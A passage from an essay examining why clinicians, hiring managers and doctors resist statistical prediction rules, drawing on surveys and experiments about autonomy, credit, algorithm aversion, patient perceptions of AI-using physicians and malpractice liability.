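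The first survey is smaller, but its respondents seem to have understood the questions better. After reading an explanation of the two methods, 43 per cent of them correctly classified three examples, compared with 7 per cent in the second survey. People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they are protecting their status. Clinicians in a study discussed by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) put this more acceptably, saying they wanted a prediction rule to guide their decisions and not to dictate them.

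**Attachment to theory.** A psychologist who has spent years learning a theory of personality will dislike hearing that a table with no theory in it predicts just as well. The "conceptually misguided" answer fits this explanation, but also fits poor training. Meehl noticed that psychologists at case conferences tended to explain away a personality profile that contradicted a junior psychiatrist's impression, but accepted an IQ score that contradicted a social worker's. They evidently trusted mechanical scores in some cases, and perhaps gave them up more readily when the scores conflicted with their own theories of the patient.

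Other evidence counts against this cause. Ruscio's *The Clinician as Subject* describes experiments by Chapman and Chapman on the belief that suspicious people draw figures with large or exaggerated eyes. The researchers showed people drawings paired with personality traits, arranged so that suspicious people were *less* likely to have drawn such eyes. Participants still reported learning from the drawings that suspicious people draw them more often. Laypeople and clinical psychologists shared many such false beliefs, so people can see a pattern that isn't there without a professional theory. Meehl is also a counterexample. He kept a picture of Freud in his office, saw patients for about a dozen hours a week, and preferred psychoanalytic therapy when it suited the patient.

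**Dislike of being outdone by machines.** Grove and Meehl observe that computer victories at chess bother even people who are not chess masters. This dislike could strengthen resistance to a computerised formula, but it cannot have started the dispute, because Burgess's tally needed only a pencil. In the depression survey, 43 per cent of clinicians said they were interested in decision support from AI, about four times the share who mainly used statistical methods. This does not suggest a general hatred of machines, although expressing interest commits a clinician to nothing.

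Grove and Meehl thought poor training was probably the largest single cause of the resistance. They believed that no more than about two dozen American psychology departments strongly taught clinical students to demand scientific proof, and that many practitioners had never heard of any comparison between clinical and mechanical prediction. There is more outside evidence for this cause than for the others. In the 2009 survey, how much a psychologist's graduate school had discussed mechanical prediction accounted for much of the link between the psychologist's other characteristics and use of the method. Neumann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a short educational video made people use a rule more and predict better. In both of their own surveys, people who read academic research or held a licence in assessment were more likely to use rules.

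Vrieze and Grove looked for traits that predicted who used mechanical rules, but none passed their check of whether the result would hold in new samples. The surveys also don't show whether training changes people or whether people who like statistics seek out the training. Some practitioners certainly don't know the evidence. *Apples Don't Fall Far From the Tree*, a study of how psychotherapists adopt new treatments, reports that most therapists in a test of its questionnaire did not know which therapies had good evidence behind them. But only 14 per cent of the non-users in the German survey said they had not known that rules predict better. More than half of that survey's respondents belonged to a group devoted to bringing science into hiring, and 87 per cent of all respondents still relied mostly on judgement. Vrieze, who helped run the 2009 survey, put a question mark after "lack of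 familiarity with evidence" in his teaching notes seven years later.

**Missing feedback.** A clinician who never learns what happened to a patient can keep believing the forecast was right. Meehl pointed out that psychiatry has no equivalent of the pathologist's report, which can show a physician after a death that the diagnosis was wrong. In an American survey published in 2008, most psychiatrists said they did not routinely use standard scales to measure how their depressed patients were doing. When clinicians do learn the outcome, hindsight makes it seem predictable, and Ruscio notes that people give more weight to facts that support what they already believe.

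Feedback alone does not seem to fix this. Goldberg told judges immediately whether they were right on each of 861 test profiles, and they were still much less accurate than a simple formula. In most of the studies that Neumann and colleagues reviewed, feedback on outcomes made people's predictions *less* accurate. Feedback can also turn people against a rule by showing them its errors, even when the rule errs less than a person does. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The missing element was probably a running score of clinicians' and a formula's accuracy on the same patients, which would have made the comparison hard to avoid.

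**The case conference.** Clinics often settle a diagnosis or a plan in a meeting, and Meehl thought the politeness of these meetings protected bad reasoning. People welcomed every remark, and no one said an argument was wrong. At one conference, a patient had seen a Ku Klux Klansman in her living room, threatening her with a knife, for several minutes. Meehl and the psychiatrist in charge took this as strong evidence of schizophrenia. A nurse objected that she herself had had an imaginary companion as a girl, and the room listened respectfully. Meehl doubted she would have told neurologists that a patient's incontinence meant little because she used to wet herself as a child.

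The comparison with neurology involves the same hospital and even the same imagined nurse, but it does not isolate the effect of good manners, since neurologists could also appeal to better-established knowledge. Meehl called his explanations impressions and said the subject deserved research. In hiring, Neumann and colleagues found that people who relied mostly on judgement often did so in a team discussion, 55 per cent of them in the first survey and 41 per cent in the second. Almost a quarter of respondents in the first survey who did not use a rule said that colleagues, managers or others involved would not accept one. Psychologists who privately trust a formula may still be reluctant to propose it to their colleagues.

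Several of these causes would produce the same behaviour in a clinic, so clinical psychology alone cannot show which of them mattered most. They lead to different expectations about other professions:

| Proposed cause | What to expect elsewhere if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing work | People who do little except forecast resist most, and resistance fades when their jobs are safe |
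| Professional self-image | Experts accept a rule as advice but oppose one that binds them, even when their jobs are safe |
| Attachment to theory | Fields with little theory adopt rules easily, and experts elsewhere prefer rules built from their own concepts |
| Dislike of machines | Experts accept a paper scoring sheet but reject the same sum from a computer |
| Poor training | People with strong statistical training use rules readily, and teaching the research increases use |
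| Missing feedback | Rules gain ground where outcomes arrive quickly and someone scores the experts and the rule side by side |
| The case conference | Experts who decide alone adopt rules sooner than those who decide in polite committees |

Forensic psychology offers a first test. Neal and Grisso (2014) surveyed forensic examiners, who assess people for the courts, in several countries and found that 74.2 per cent of their evaluations used structured tools, with an average of four tools per case. This figure includes tools that leave the final judgement to the examiner as well as actuarial ones, so it is not comparable with the 31 per cent in the 2009 survey. Still, forensic examiners are psychologists and psychiatrists too, and they seem unlikely to have very different theories from other clinicians or much less professional pride. But they have many published tools made for the questions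 courts ask, and opposing lawyers can make them defend their reasoning in public. Either difference could explain why they use the tools so often. Their behaviour also fits the self-image account, since the tools they use often leave them the final judgement.

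## Hiring: autonomy, credit and the interview

Surveys can't easily separate these causes, but an experiment can vary one while holding the others constant. Psychologists have run such experiments on hiring, where managers choose between applicants using tests, application forms and interviews.

### What judgement costs an employer

Hiring also has its own comparison of the two methods. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples of workers and students for whom both experts and a formula had forecast the same outcome. The experts knew the jobs and organisations in question, and many of them had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The figures are average correlations with the outcome:

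| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The strictest estimate is for a formula whose weights come from one group of applicants and stay fixed for the next. On this estimate, the experts tie with the formula on two of the five outcomes, but the formula still predicts job performance clearly better. An employer that keeps refining the weights should do somewhat better than this estimate. The formula's correlation of 0.44 with job performance accounts for about 19 per cent of the differences in performance, and the experts' correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8 per cent.

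Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 graduate students, whose faculty predicted their success better than the formula did. Yet in a 1987 survey cited by Kuncel and colleagues, only 2 per cent of people who assessed individual job candidates relied purely on mechanical methods, and close to half mixed statistics with judgement.

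### Why interviews feel informative

Employers often know that tests work. *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (Highhouse, 2008) describes a survey of 206 human resources professionals who agreed, by more than three to one, that tests are an effective way to judge candidates. They also agreed, by more than three to one, that you learn more from an informal talk with a candidate.

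Highhouse and two colleagues had earlier asked retail managers to judge hypothetical applicants whose extraversion and mental ability had been measured, one by an interview and the other by a written test. The managers gave more weight to whichever trait the interview had measured. So part of the resistance in hiring is to the kind of evidence, as well as to how it is combined.

Highhouse traces this trust to the beliefs that a good enough assessor could predict an employee's success almost perfectly and that experience makes people better at judging applicants. Anyone who holds the first belief will be disappointed by a formula whose accuracy is reported honestly. A psychologist once told a client that a test of mechanical comprehension had a validity of 0.50, which is high for this field. A senior company official replied, "I fail to see the basis for your enthusiasm." Highhouse inferred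 these beliefs from other research and did not test them directly.

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012), in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, tested whether an interview can feel useful when the answers mean nothing. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer can ask each person different questions. Seventy-six students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes, then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, they also saw the student's previous average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor.

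In one group, interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and halfway through the interview the interviewee secretly began answering at random. The interviewee answered yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. The last two words of "Do you study every night?" begin with E and N, which are in different halves, so the answer would be no.

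None of these interviews broke down. When asked whether they had learned something valuable for their prediction, interviewers who had received random answers gave an average rating of 3.31 out of 4. The average was 3.00 for those who had received truthful answers to the same type of question and 3.12 for those who had held an ordinary conversation. These differences were small enough to be chance.

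The interviews also seemed to make predictions worse. After an interview, the students' predictions correlated 0.31 with the actual grades. Most of the students also predicted the grades of someone they had not interviewed, using only the file, and those predictions correlated 0.61. The previous average alone correlated 0.65. Dana and colleagues think that irrelevant details from the conversation distracted the students from the one fact that mattered.

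The loss of accuracy is less certain than the false confidence. The first study had only five interviewees and seven semester averages to predict. In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight other people, and predictions were about equally accurate with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). But viewers were again falsely confident. They found random interviews as informative as truthful ones. Even after learning that half the recordings were random, 19 of the 32 people who had watched a random one judged it genuine. In a third study, 57 per cent of 169 students expected a random interview to produce better predictions than no interview.

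These were students, not professional interviewers, but a manager's experience may not correct the mistake. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on Highhouse's article, points out that managers get late and partial feedback on the people they hire. Managers often hear nothing about the people they reject, and probably assume they were right to reject them.

Dana and colleagues describe how a new law in 1979 forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of medical school and one further year of training, these students did not differ meaningfully from those the school had originally chosen.

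### Autonomy and credit

False confidence can explain why managers think they don't need a formula. Other experiments have examined what managers think they would lose by using one.

*Need for Autonomy and Resistance to Standardized Employee Selection Practices* (Nolan and Highhouse, 2014) gave people a hypothetical hiring decision. Participants thought they would have less autonomy with a structured interview, which has fixed questions and scoring, than with an unstructured one, and less if they combined the results with a formula instead of intuition. A second experiment varied how much freedom the standard procedures left, and this changed how willing people were to use them. This is better evidence of autonomy's effect than a survey in which people name autonomy as a reason.

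Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016), in *Threat of Technological Unemployment*, tested one of Meehl's explanations, that professionals fear a rule will make them seem less valuable. In the first of two studies, 468 people read about a manager who had just hired someone. The manager had used either a structured or an unstructured interview, and either a formula or intuition to reach the overall evaluation. Some readers learned that the new employee had succeeded, others that the employee had failed, and the rest learned nothing about the outcome.

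Readers gave managers less credit for the decision if they had used the structured interview or the formula. According to *Hiring Managers Fear Being Replaced by Technology* (2016), a NeoAcademic blog post about the research, each of these accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in how far readers thought the manager had caused and controlled the decision. Whether the employee succeeded made almost no difference to these ratings. A manager who follows a rule may therefore get less credit for a good hire and less blame for a bad one, which could make rules attractive in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences for the person who makes them.

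In the second study, 150 people with hiring experience expected to lose credit in this way. Those who expected to lose more credit were less willing to use the standard methods, apparently because they worried about how much their employer would value them.

In *Threat of Technological Unemployment, Use Intentions, and the Promotion of Structured Interviews*, Nolan, Dalal and Carter (2020) repeated the test with 360 people who had hiring experience. This time, each participant compared the two interviews side by side. The structured version included a formula for the final score, and the candidate with the highest score got the job.

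| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Unstructured interview | Structured interview |
|---|---|---|
| Others would see the decision as mine | 4.17 | 2.85 |
| Using it would make me seem less valuable | 2.21 | 2.80 |
| I would use it | 3.28 | 2.98 |

The difference in the last row is small, but it may combine two opposing effects, which the study estimated with a statistical model. In the model, people expected less credit if they used the structured interview and therefore worried about seeming less valuable, which lowered their intention to use it by 0.60 points. After accounting for credit and worry, participants preferred the structured interview by 0.33 points. If the model is right, many people would choose the structured interview as long as using it did not make them look less important. But participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so someone who disliked the structured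 interview for another reason might have marked it down on every question.

Both papers call this fear the "threat of technological unemployment", but the name is misleading because their questions were about whether colleagues would value the manager less, which is closer to professional standing than to losing a job. The structured interview in the scenario also needed only a list of questions and a scoring sheet, so dislike of machines is not needed to explain why people expected to lose credit.

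Some participants in the 2020 study also read that structured interviews typically account for 32 per cent of the variation in later job performance, compared with 4 per cent for unstructured ones. This information made the unstructured interview more threatening, raising its average rating from 1.83 to 2.38. Participants may have worried about being seen to use the worse method. The researchers had instead expected the structured interview to become more threatening, because it belittles the manager's own judgement.

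When the researchers presented this evidence as a loss from using unstructured interviews, 60 per cent of participants preferred the structured interview, compared with 36 per cent of those who had read no evidence. When they presented it as a gain from using structured interviews, 49 per cent preferred the structured interview, which was not clearly different from 36 per cent. Each group had only about 50 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, concern for reputation might make people more willing to use a rule where their colleagues know the evidence for it.

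### Overrides in fifteen firms

The participants in these experiments only imagined hiring someone. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The data covered about 300,000 hires, according to *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, an ERE article for recruiters. The test graded each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a lower-graded applicant over a higher-graded one.

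Among managers with similar applicant pools, those with more apparent overrides of the test made worse hires on average. The main measure of a hire was how long the worker stayed, because the firms lost money when people left soon after paid training. If most overrides had rested on useful knowledge about the applicants, managers who made more of them should have hired better workers. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrode the test out of bias or error, though some overrides may still have rested on real knowledge.

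The study did not randomly assign how often managers overrode the test. Some green applicants may have turned down the job, so a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have overridden the test. Length of service is also only part of what makes a good employee. But these managers were making real hiring decisions, so the study is a useful check on the experiments that used hypothetical ones.

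### Algorithm aversion

A manager who uses a test will eventually see it recommend someone who turns out badly. Highhouse argues that a formula makes its errors visible, while the errors of intuition stay vague. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined how people react to seeing a formula's errors.

In several of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's practice forecasts and how far off each one was. Others made practice forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's accuracy or their own.

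In the first experiment, about two thirds of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model. Only about a quarter of those who had seen them did, though the model was more accurate than the participants. Even people who had watched the model outperform them often went back to their own judgement. They seem to have forgiven their own mistakes more easily than the model's.

The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test, knowing that the model was typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles. Only about a third chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In another experiment, participants chose the model about as often when the limit was 2 percentiles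 as when it was 10. People wanted some say in the forecast but did not seem to care much how large it was.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. The advice was the same number for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

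The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had not seen the model's forecasts also chose the model. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. They also found that professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made the professionals less accurate.

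Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies of this kind in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and found that people tended to prefer AI to humans when they thought the AI was more capable and the decision did not need to be tailored to an individual. When either condition was missing, people tended to prefer a human. Most managers probably think choosing an employee requires attention to the individual, so they could resist a formula for hiring while accepting one for forecasting sales.

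### The causes these experiments support

Loss of autonomy and loss of credit have the best experimental support. Both fit the idea that professional self-image drives resistance, as does people's readiness to accept a rule they can adjust slightly. The evidence that loss of credit affects behaviour is weaker, because the studies measured what people said they would do, not what they did at work.

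Misplaced confidence in one's own impressions is also a well-supported explanation for why people reject formulas. Surveys of people's reasons are likely to miss it, because an interviewer who has formed a convincing picture of someone from random answers will not report having been fooled.

The results for training and feedback are mixed. Many human resources professionals know that tests work but still prefer to talk to the candidate, though evidence about validity did change some people's choices. People turned against the model after seeing its errors, whether alone or alongside human errors, which weakens the case that a running score would be enough to persuade experts to use a model. None of these experiments isolated the effect of fearing job loss or of being attached to a theory.

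An employer who wants managers to accept a rule therefore has a reason to leave them some freedom, but the 15 firms did worse where managers used their freedom most. Employers could address both concerns by limiting adjustments, since people in the 2018 experiments accepted limits so tight that their changes could do little damage. Kuncel and colleagues suggest letting experts make limited adjustments to a formula's score and having them record the reason for each one. Employers could later use those notes to learn which kinds of adjustment had improved on the formula.

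## Medicine: blame, liability and the doctor's reputation

A doctor who writes down the reason for overriding a rule may be writing evidence for a lawsuit. Patients and colleagues also judge doctors by how they reach a diagnosis, so it can be sensible for a doctor to avoid a rule even when using it would be better for the patient. Researchers have tested both pressures in experiments. In one well-documented case, hospitals tried a rule and mostly gave it up, though blame seems to have played little part.

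### The Leeds abdominal pain program

In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues tested a computer program on 304 patients who came to the General Infirmary in Leeds with sudden abdominal pain. The team entered the symptoms and signs that a registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, had recorded on first seeing each patient. The program calculated the probability of each of seven conditions, including "non-specific" pain with no apparent cause. The doctors treating the patients did not see the results.

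The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 279 cases (91.8 per cent). The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6 per cent), despite often examining the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly classed non-specific pain as appendicitis 6 times. The senior doctors identified 75 and made the same mistake 27 times. This mistake can lead a surgeon to remove a healthy appendix.

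As Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the program used Bayes' rule, which combines how common a disease is with how often it produces a given sign. About 28 per cent of the Leeds patients had appendicitis and 49 per cent had non-specific pain. Suppose a sign appears in 70 per cent of patients with appendicitis and 20 per cent of those with non-specific pain. Among 100 patients, it would appear in 28 × 0.7 = 19.6 with appendicitis and 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 with non-specific pain. A patient with the sign is twice as likely to have appendicitis as non-specific pain.

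The program calculated with probabilities taken from the records of past patients, and it did significantly worse when the researchers used doctors' own estimates instead. But probabilities from one hospital may not apply at another. If family doctors elsewhere refer milder cases, perhaps only 14 per cent of patients have appendicitis and 70 per cent have non-specific pain. Out of every 100 patients, the same sign would then appear in 9.8 with appendicitis and 14 with non-specific pain, so non-specific pain would be the better guess. Hasman adds that doctors in different hospitals used the same medical terms differently, which could make the program dangerous.

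*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of a diagnostic program in eight British centres with 16,737 patients. After the centres introduced the program, the accuracy of the first doctor's diagnosis rose from 45.6 to 65.3 per cent. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

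These figures compare the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Part of the gain also came from doctors who had previously recorded no diagnosis, which counted as an error. The computer was only one part of the package. In a comparison within the trial, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent when doctors filled in a standard form listing what to ask and examine, and to 64.8 per cent when they also used the computer, so more than half of the gain came from the form. The program itself was right in only 68 per cent of the cases in which the doctors used it and the team knew the final diagnosis.

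The program did worse in later tests. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tried it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48 to 59 per cent of cases, while the doctors were right in 65 per cent. In a review published the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton called the system "little used" and many of the studies flawed. He accepted that patients had done better where hospitals introduced it, but mainly credited the forms and the feedback doctors received. The forms did not help everywhere, however. Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson (2015), in *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance in Patients*, found that doctors at a Swedish hospital were right in 54 per cent of cases with a structured form, compared with 58 per cent before.

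Seven health districts in north-west England began using the program in 1987, and only two still used it routinely a year later. Clyma and Lancaster interviewed the people involved for *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) and identified three main reasons why the others did not: senior doctors did not support it, junior doctors disliked it, and there were too few clerical staff. Hasman thinks it was too slow, at five minutes a patient for doctors who saw 15 to 20 patients a day. He also suspects doctors rarely felt they needed it. In a Dutch study of a similar aid for treating fractures, junior doctors were more than 90 per cent confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60 per cent of the time.

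None of these reasons has much to do with blame. Unlike the many psychologists who rejected mechanical prediction, the doctors in the eight-centre trial did not reject the idea itself. Of the 76 users who answered a survey, only four disapproved of the program on principle, and nearly all thought it should be more widely available. Unsurprisingly, busy doctors stopped using a slow program whose accuracy varied from one hospital to the next.

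### What patients and colleagues think

People may respect a doctor less for using a computer diagnostic aid, even a fast and accurate one. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments in which people read about a consultation and rated the doctor. The readers included students, 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room and 131 medical students. In every experiment, the doctor who used no aid got the highest rating for diagnostic ability. Telling readers that a prestigious medical centre had developed the aid did not help.

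More recent experiments have replaced the decision aid with AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a doctor who was choosing a drug for a patient with diabetes. The doctor either used no AI, used it to check a decision, or relied on it as the main tool. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Some versions did not mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for diagnosis, treatment or paperwork.

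| Who rated the doctor, and on what | Use of AI | Rating without AI | Rating with AI | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, on clinical skill, from 1 to 7 (Yang and colleagues) | Main tool | 5.93 | 3.79 | 1.5 |
| | To check a decision | 5.93 | 4.99 | 0.6 |
| Public, on competence, from 1 to 5 (Reis and colleagues) | Treatment | 3.85 | 3.58 | 0.3 |
| | Diagnosis | 3.85 | 3.66 | 0.2 |
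| | Paperwork | 3.85 | 3.71 | 0.2 |

Clinicians penalized doctors for using AI far more than the public did, although the same clinicians rated AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments. Some of their reaction may have been reasonable. A doctor who lets a chatbot choose a drug is not following a validated formula, and a colleague might fairly doubt that doctor's skill. But that doesn't explain a penalty for using AI for paperwork, which doesn't show how a doctor makes a diagnosis. The clinicians' survey went to about 4,000 people, and those who replied may not be typical.

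*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger public reaction. In the study, 1,030 American adults saw advertisements for doctors who said either that they used AI for diagnosis and treatment or that they never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI about half a standard deviation less competent and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The penalty was larger among people under 45, so it may not fade as a generation used to AI grows older. But a promise never to use AI may itself attract people, which would exaggerate the penalty.

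Patients are less critical of their own doctors for using AI. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change, and some saw using AI as a sign of keeping up to date. They already knew their doctors, while people in the experiments were judging strangers and had little to go on besides the use of an aid. New or junior doctors may therefore risk more harm to their reputation by using an aid than doctors whom patients have trusted for years.

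Trust in a doctor's decision can also depend on when the doctor sees the AI's suggestion. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four eye consultations. On a seven-point scale, they trusted the decision less when the AI suggested a diagnosis (5.00) than when it only highlighted features of the image (5.37). A second experiment with 570 people found the same difference when the doctor saw the image and the AI's suggestion together, but not when the doctor had first assessed the image independently. The type of AI did not clearly change people's willingness to follow the doctor's advice in either experiment.

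### What mock jurors decide

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers study liability by giving invented cases to members of the public. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006), in *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, sent a film of a realistic trial to 1,000 American adults and got usable answers from 655. The case involved harm to a patient with possible appendicitis. In some versions, the doctor had used the Alvarado score, a points-based score for appendicitis, and had either followed it or gone against it.

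Their final report, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), concluded that using the aid made no difference to whether jurors thought the doctor had met the standard of care. But jurors who found against the doctor wanted a harsher punishment if he had gone against the aid than if he had followed it. The earlier report had found more verdicts against doctors who ignored a high score, so the effect of going against the aid on the verdict is uncertain.

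The penalty for disagreeing is clearer in a study of AI in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. These are the results for a missed brain bleed:

| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
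| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and jurors learned how often scans it calls clear are not | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

These verdicts could make an accurate aid unattractive to radiologists. Suppose a radiologist without AI misses ten bleeds, each miss leads to a trial, and real juries decide as these people did. The radiologist can expect to lose 5.6 cases. Now suppose that with AI the radiologist catches two of the ten, and that the AI flagged seven of the eight still missed. The expected losses are 7 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.50, or 5.75 cases. The radiologist can expect to lose slightly more cases with AI, even though two more patients get treatment in time.

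The result depends on how often the radiologist heeds the AI. If the AI prevented five of the ten misses, the radiologist would expect to lose fewer than four cases even if it had flagged all the others. The penalty therefore discourages doctors from using an aid they expect to overrule often. If the hospital requires the aid, the same penalty encourages them to agree with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients. Fear of liability could therefore prevent well-founded overrides as well as the careless ones that Grove and Meehl criticised.

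*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020), a study of 2,000 American adults, found a similar incentive, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care reduced their risk of being held liable, but those who rejected its advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead did not.

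Lawyers and hospitals can reduce the penalty. Telling jurors how often the AI errs helped the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which reading the scan twice also helped. Nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors found against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Juries and patients both seem to prefer a doctor who forms a judgement before consulting the AI, but a second reading takes time, and neither experiment tested whether it leads to better diagnoses.

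### "Cookbook medicine"

Doctors have objected to written guidelines as well as computers. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for treating a condition, usually written by a committee that has reviewed the research. Critics call treatment by guideline "cookbook medicine", meaning that the doctor follows a recipe for the disease and ignores the patient. Meehl had used "cookbook" approvingly when he asked for a good one for psychologists. The critics have a point about patients with several illnesses, since a treatment recommended for one illness may make another worse. But their pride is also hurt by the suggestion that their work takes no special skill.

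Guidelines spread anyway as part of evidence-based medicine, a movement named in the early 1990s. It asks doctors to rely more on systematic research, especially randomised trials, than on habit or senior colleagues' opinions. In 1996 David Sackett, one of its founders, replied to the charge that it was "cookbook" medicine by saying that research should inform a doctor's expertise but could not replace it.

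In *The Gold Standard* (2003), the sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg argue that evidence-based medicine succeeded because it helped the profession keep its authority. Insurers and governments had begun to question why doctors treated similar patients so differently. By writing guidelines themselves, medical societies could answer this criticism without letting outsiders decide what good practice was, though individual doctors lost some freedom. Timmermans and Berg also found that staff adjusted standard protocols to fit local conditions, and that the protocols often worked only because of these adjustments.

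Their account fits the evidence from hiring that people accept a rule more readily if they keep some control over it. It also means that the spread of evidence-based medicine moved doctors only part of the way toward mechanical rules. The movement changed which evidence doctors were supposed to use, but usually left them to combine it with everything else they knew about the patient.

### Which rules doctors adopt

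Some mechanical rules have become routine in medicine. Delivery-room staff around the world use the Apgar score, which gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. In the United States, a formula based on blood tests has largely determined who is first in line for a donated liver since 2002. If the formula, called the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, understates how urgently a patient needs a transplant, doctors can ask a review board for an exception. This process is close to the high bar for overrides that Grove and Meehl recommended.

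Both rules are quick and use information that staff would collect anyway, and neither contradicts a doctor's diagnosis. The liver formula also settles a dispute between hospitals. Each doctor wants an organ for their own patient, and so has good reason to want a rule that binds the others. The Leeds program, by contrast, took five minutes and addressed a question that surgeons believed they could already answer. These are only a few cases, chosen with their outcomes known, but they suggest that doctors accept a rule more easily when it solves a problem they know they have.

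Giving doctors a calculated probability has generally done little by itself to improve care. Rules have had more effect when hospitals built them into their procedures, for example by specifying which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. A doctor who follows hospital procedure may also feel less exposed to blame than one who chooses to consult a formula.

Sometimes doctors ignore a rule because it is bad. A 2012 review found that most prediction studies in leading medical journals did not follow current recommendations on method. In his notes *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004, since updated), the statistician Cosma Shalizi takes seriously an emergency doctor's complaint that decision rules are ruining medicine. He writes that if the complaint is right, the rules in question seem useless and possibly harmful.

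A rule can be accurate without improving on doctors' own judgment. Suppose 5 of 100 patients with a head injury have a dangerous bleed, and a rule finds all 5 by sending 40 patients for a scan. If a competent doctor would have found the same 5 by scanning 20, following the rule only adds 20 scans. To find out whether a rule helps, researchers have to compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't, as the eight-centre trial tried to do.

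Shalizi replies that a rule a good clinician doesn't need might still bring a bad one up to standard, though he thinks this would be hard to assess. The abdominal pain studies partly support this idea. The program was less accurate than the Scottish doctors, who were right 65 per cent of the time, but the junior doctors in the eight-centre trial were right only 46 per cent of the time at the start, so they had more to gain. A hospital could ask only its weaker doctors to use such a rule, but patients and colleagues would then have a better reason to think less of anyone who used it.

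## Actuaries, army engineers and weather forecasters: when rules gain ground

Medical societies wrote guidelines partly because insurers and governments had begun to question doctors' decisions. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that professions often commit to numerical rules when outsiders stop trusting their judgement. According to *The Sociology of Quantification* (2018), a review of research on how societies use numbers, his book is the nearest thing the field has to a common theory.

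Porter's cases include Victorian actuaries, who kept their discretion, and American army engineers, who lost much of theirs. Weather forecasters, by contrast, came to use rules while their employer routinely scored their forecasts against the weather that followed.

### The actuaries' testimony

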